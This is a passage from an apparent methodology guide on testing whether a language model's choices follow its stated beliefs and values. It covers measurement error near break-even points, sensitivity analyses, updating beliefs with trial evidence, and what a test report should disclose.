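With ρ = 0.2 and θ = 1, this is 0.55 and the corrected slope is 1.09. But if the errors are independent and the model reports only half of each effect it believes in, θ is 0.5 and the corrected slope is 0.47, so the model gives its true beliefs less than half the weight it should. Asking the same questions again wouldn't reveal this.

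### Mistakes near the break-even point

Measurement error matters most when an action is close to its break-even point, because a small error can reverse the prediction. The table groups the 100 actions by how far the believed effect, averaged over five pairs of answers, is from break-even.

| Believed effect | Actions | Accepted | Rejected | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points below break-even | 15 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
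| Up to 10 points below | 12 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Up to 10 points above | 23 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| More than 10 points above | 50 | 46 | 4 | 4 |

Only 35 of the actions are within 10 points of break-even, but they account for 15 of the 21 mismatches. The averaged effects have a standard error of about 5 points. If the model's true belief is 3 points above break-even, the measured effect has a 28% chance of falling below break-even. If the true belief is 10 points above, the chance is 2%. With only one pair of answers, these chances would be 40% and 19%.

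These errors aren't spread evenly between accepted and rejected actions. Suppose two actions both have measured effects just below break-even, but the model's true belief is above break-even for one of them. A coherent model will accept that one, and the tester will wrongly record an unjustified acceptance. Keogh and White describe how, in general, dividing a noisy measurement into categories can make the classification errors depend on the outcome, even if the original errors didn't.

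For the 35 actions near break-even, the average chance that the true belief is on the other side of break-even from the measured one is about one in five. A perfectly coherent model would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in this test. We can't just subtract 7 from 21, because noise can also hide real failures. But the 6 mismatches more than 10 points from break-even are hard to explain as random error in the beliefs.

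### How wrong would the beliefs have to be?

A sensitivity analysis shows how large an error would change the conclusion. If all the reported effects might be too high or too low by the same amount, the tester can adjust them and count the mismatches again.

| Adjustment to every believed effect | Unexplained rejections | Unjustified acceptances | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 4 | 24 | 28% |
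| None | 12 | 9 | 21% |
| 10 points higher | 17 | 2 | 19% |

Lowering the effects explains more of the rejections but makes more of the acceptances look unjustified. Raising them does the opposite. With a large enough increase, every action looks justified and the residual rate returns to the apparent rate of 30%. A uniform error in the effects can't explain away the result, because the model wrongly rejects some actions and wrongly accepts others.

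The tester can also assume that every error goes in the direction that would make the model's choice coherent, which is the most generous assumption. If each believed effect could be wrong by up to 5 points, 12 mismatches would remain. With errors of up to 10 points, 6 would remain, and with errors of up to 20 points, 2 would remain. Removing the most extreme mismatch would require an error of 24 points, nearly five times the standard error.

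The tester should run the same analysis on the utilities. The model rejected draining ponds even though its believed effect, 0.35, was above the break-even point of 0.20. If the end were worth 5 units instead of 10, the break-even point would be 0.40 and the rejection would be coherent.

### Changing a belief with evidence

If doubt explains the 18 coherent rejections, the model should accept those actions once it believes they work well enough. The tester adds trial results showing that each action is effective, then asks in one context how effective the model believes the action is and in another whether it would choose it. Both contexts include the results. Trial results are better than a stated probability because the tester can check how much the model's own estimate changes.

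In the example, the model's estimate of the effect rises above break-even for 15 of the 18 actions, and the model now accepts 11 of these. It still rejects the 3 actions for which its estimate didn't rise enough. When the tester instead adds equally long text with no information about the effect, the model accepts only 2 of the 18. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the evidence rather than the longer prompt.

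The model still rejects 4 actions that its new beliefs seem to justify. Doubt may not have been the only reason for the original rejections, or the trial results may have changed how the model values the action or the end. The tester should measure those values again with the trial results present before calling these choices incoherent.

Encouraging text might also make the model more agreeable. To check this, the tester gives evidence against 20 of the actions that the model had coherently accepted. The believed effect falls below break-even for 16 of them, and the model now rejects 13 of the 16. Its choices therefore follow its beliefs whether the believed effect rises or falls, though not every time.

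### What a report must disclose

General reporting standards cover part of what a reader needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety evaluations, calls for developers to describe their prompts, sampling settings, tools and any fine-tuning. *GUIDE-LLM* is a checklist for studies that use language models in behavioural and social science. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring the components of a concept separately and documenting each change made while refining a test. Both recommendations apply to means-ends tests, although most of these would fall outside the document's scope because it doesn't cover tests of how models tend to behave.

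For a means-ends test, a report should also include:

- how the tester chose the ends, and how many failed the stability check;
- the full text of the preference, belief, choice and no-effect prompts, including the alternative to each action;
- the exact model version, the test dates, the reasoning settings, and the number of samples and wordings;
- the believed effect, value of the end, direct value and share of acceptances for every action, with the variation between samples;
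- the prediction rule, when the tester fixed it, and how it treated ties, refusals to answer and unclear answers;
- the apparent and residual rates, with unexplained rejections and unjustified acceptances counted separately;
- the retest results, the uncertainty intervals and the sensitivity analysis;
- how beliefs and choices changed when the model received new evidence.

The separate counts matter because a residual rate of 21% could mean that a model rejects 21 actions it believes are worthwhile, or that it accepts 21 it believes are not. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each case.

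The report should also state which actions the rate describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common benchmark analyses can rely on hidden assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. The 21% rate is for these 100 actions, and applying it to others assumes that the tester's sample is typical of them. A tester who deliberately wrote many actions close to break-even would have found a higher rate.

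Finally, the tester should publish the individual answers. A reader who thinks the programme's direct cost should be 2 instead of 1, or that the model's reports understate its beliefs by half, can then recalculate the residual rate.
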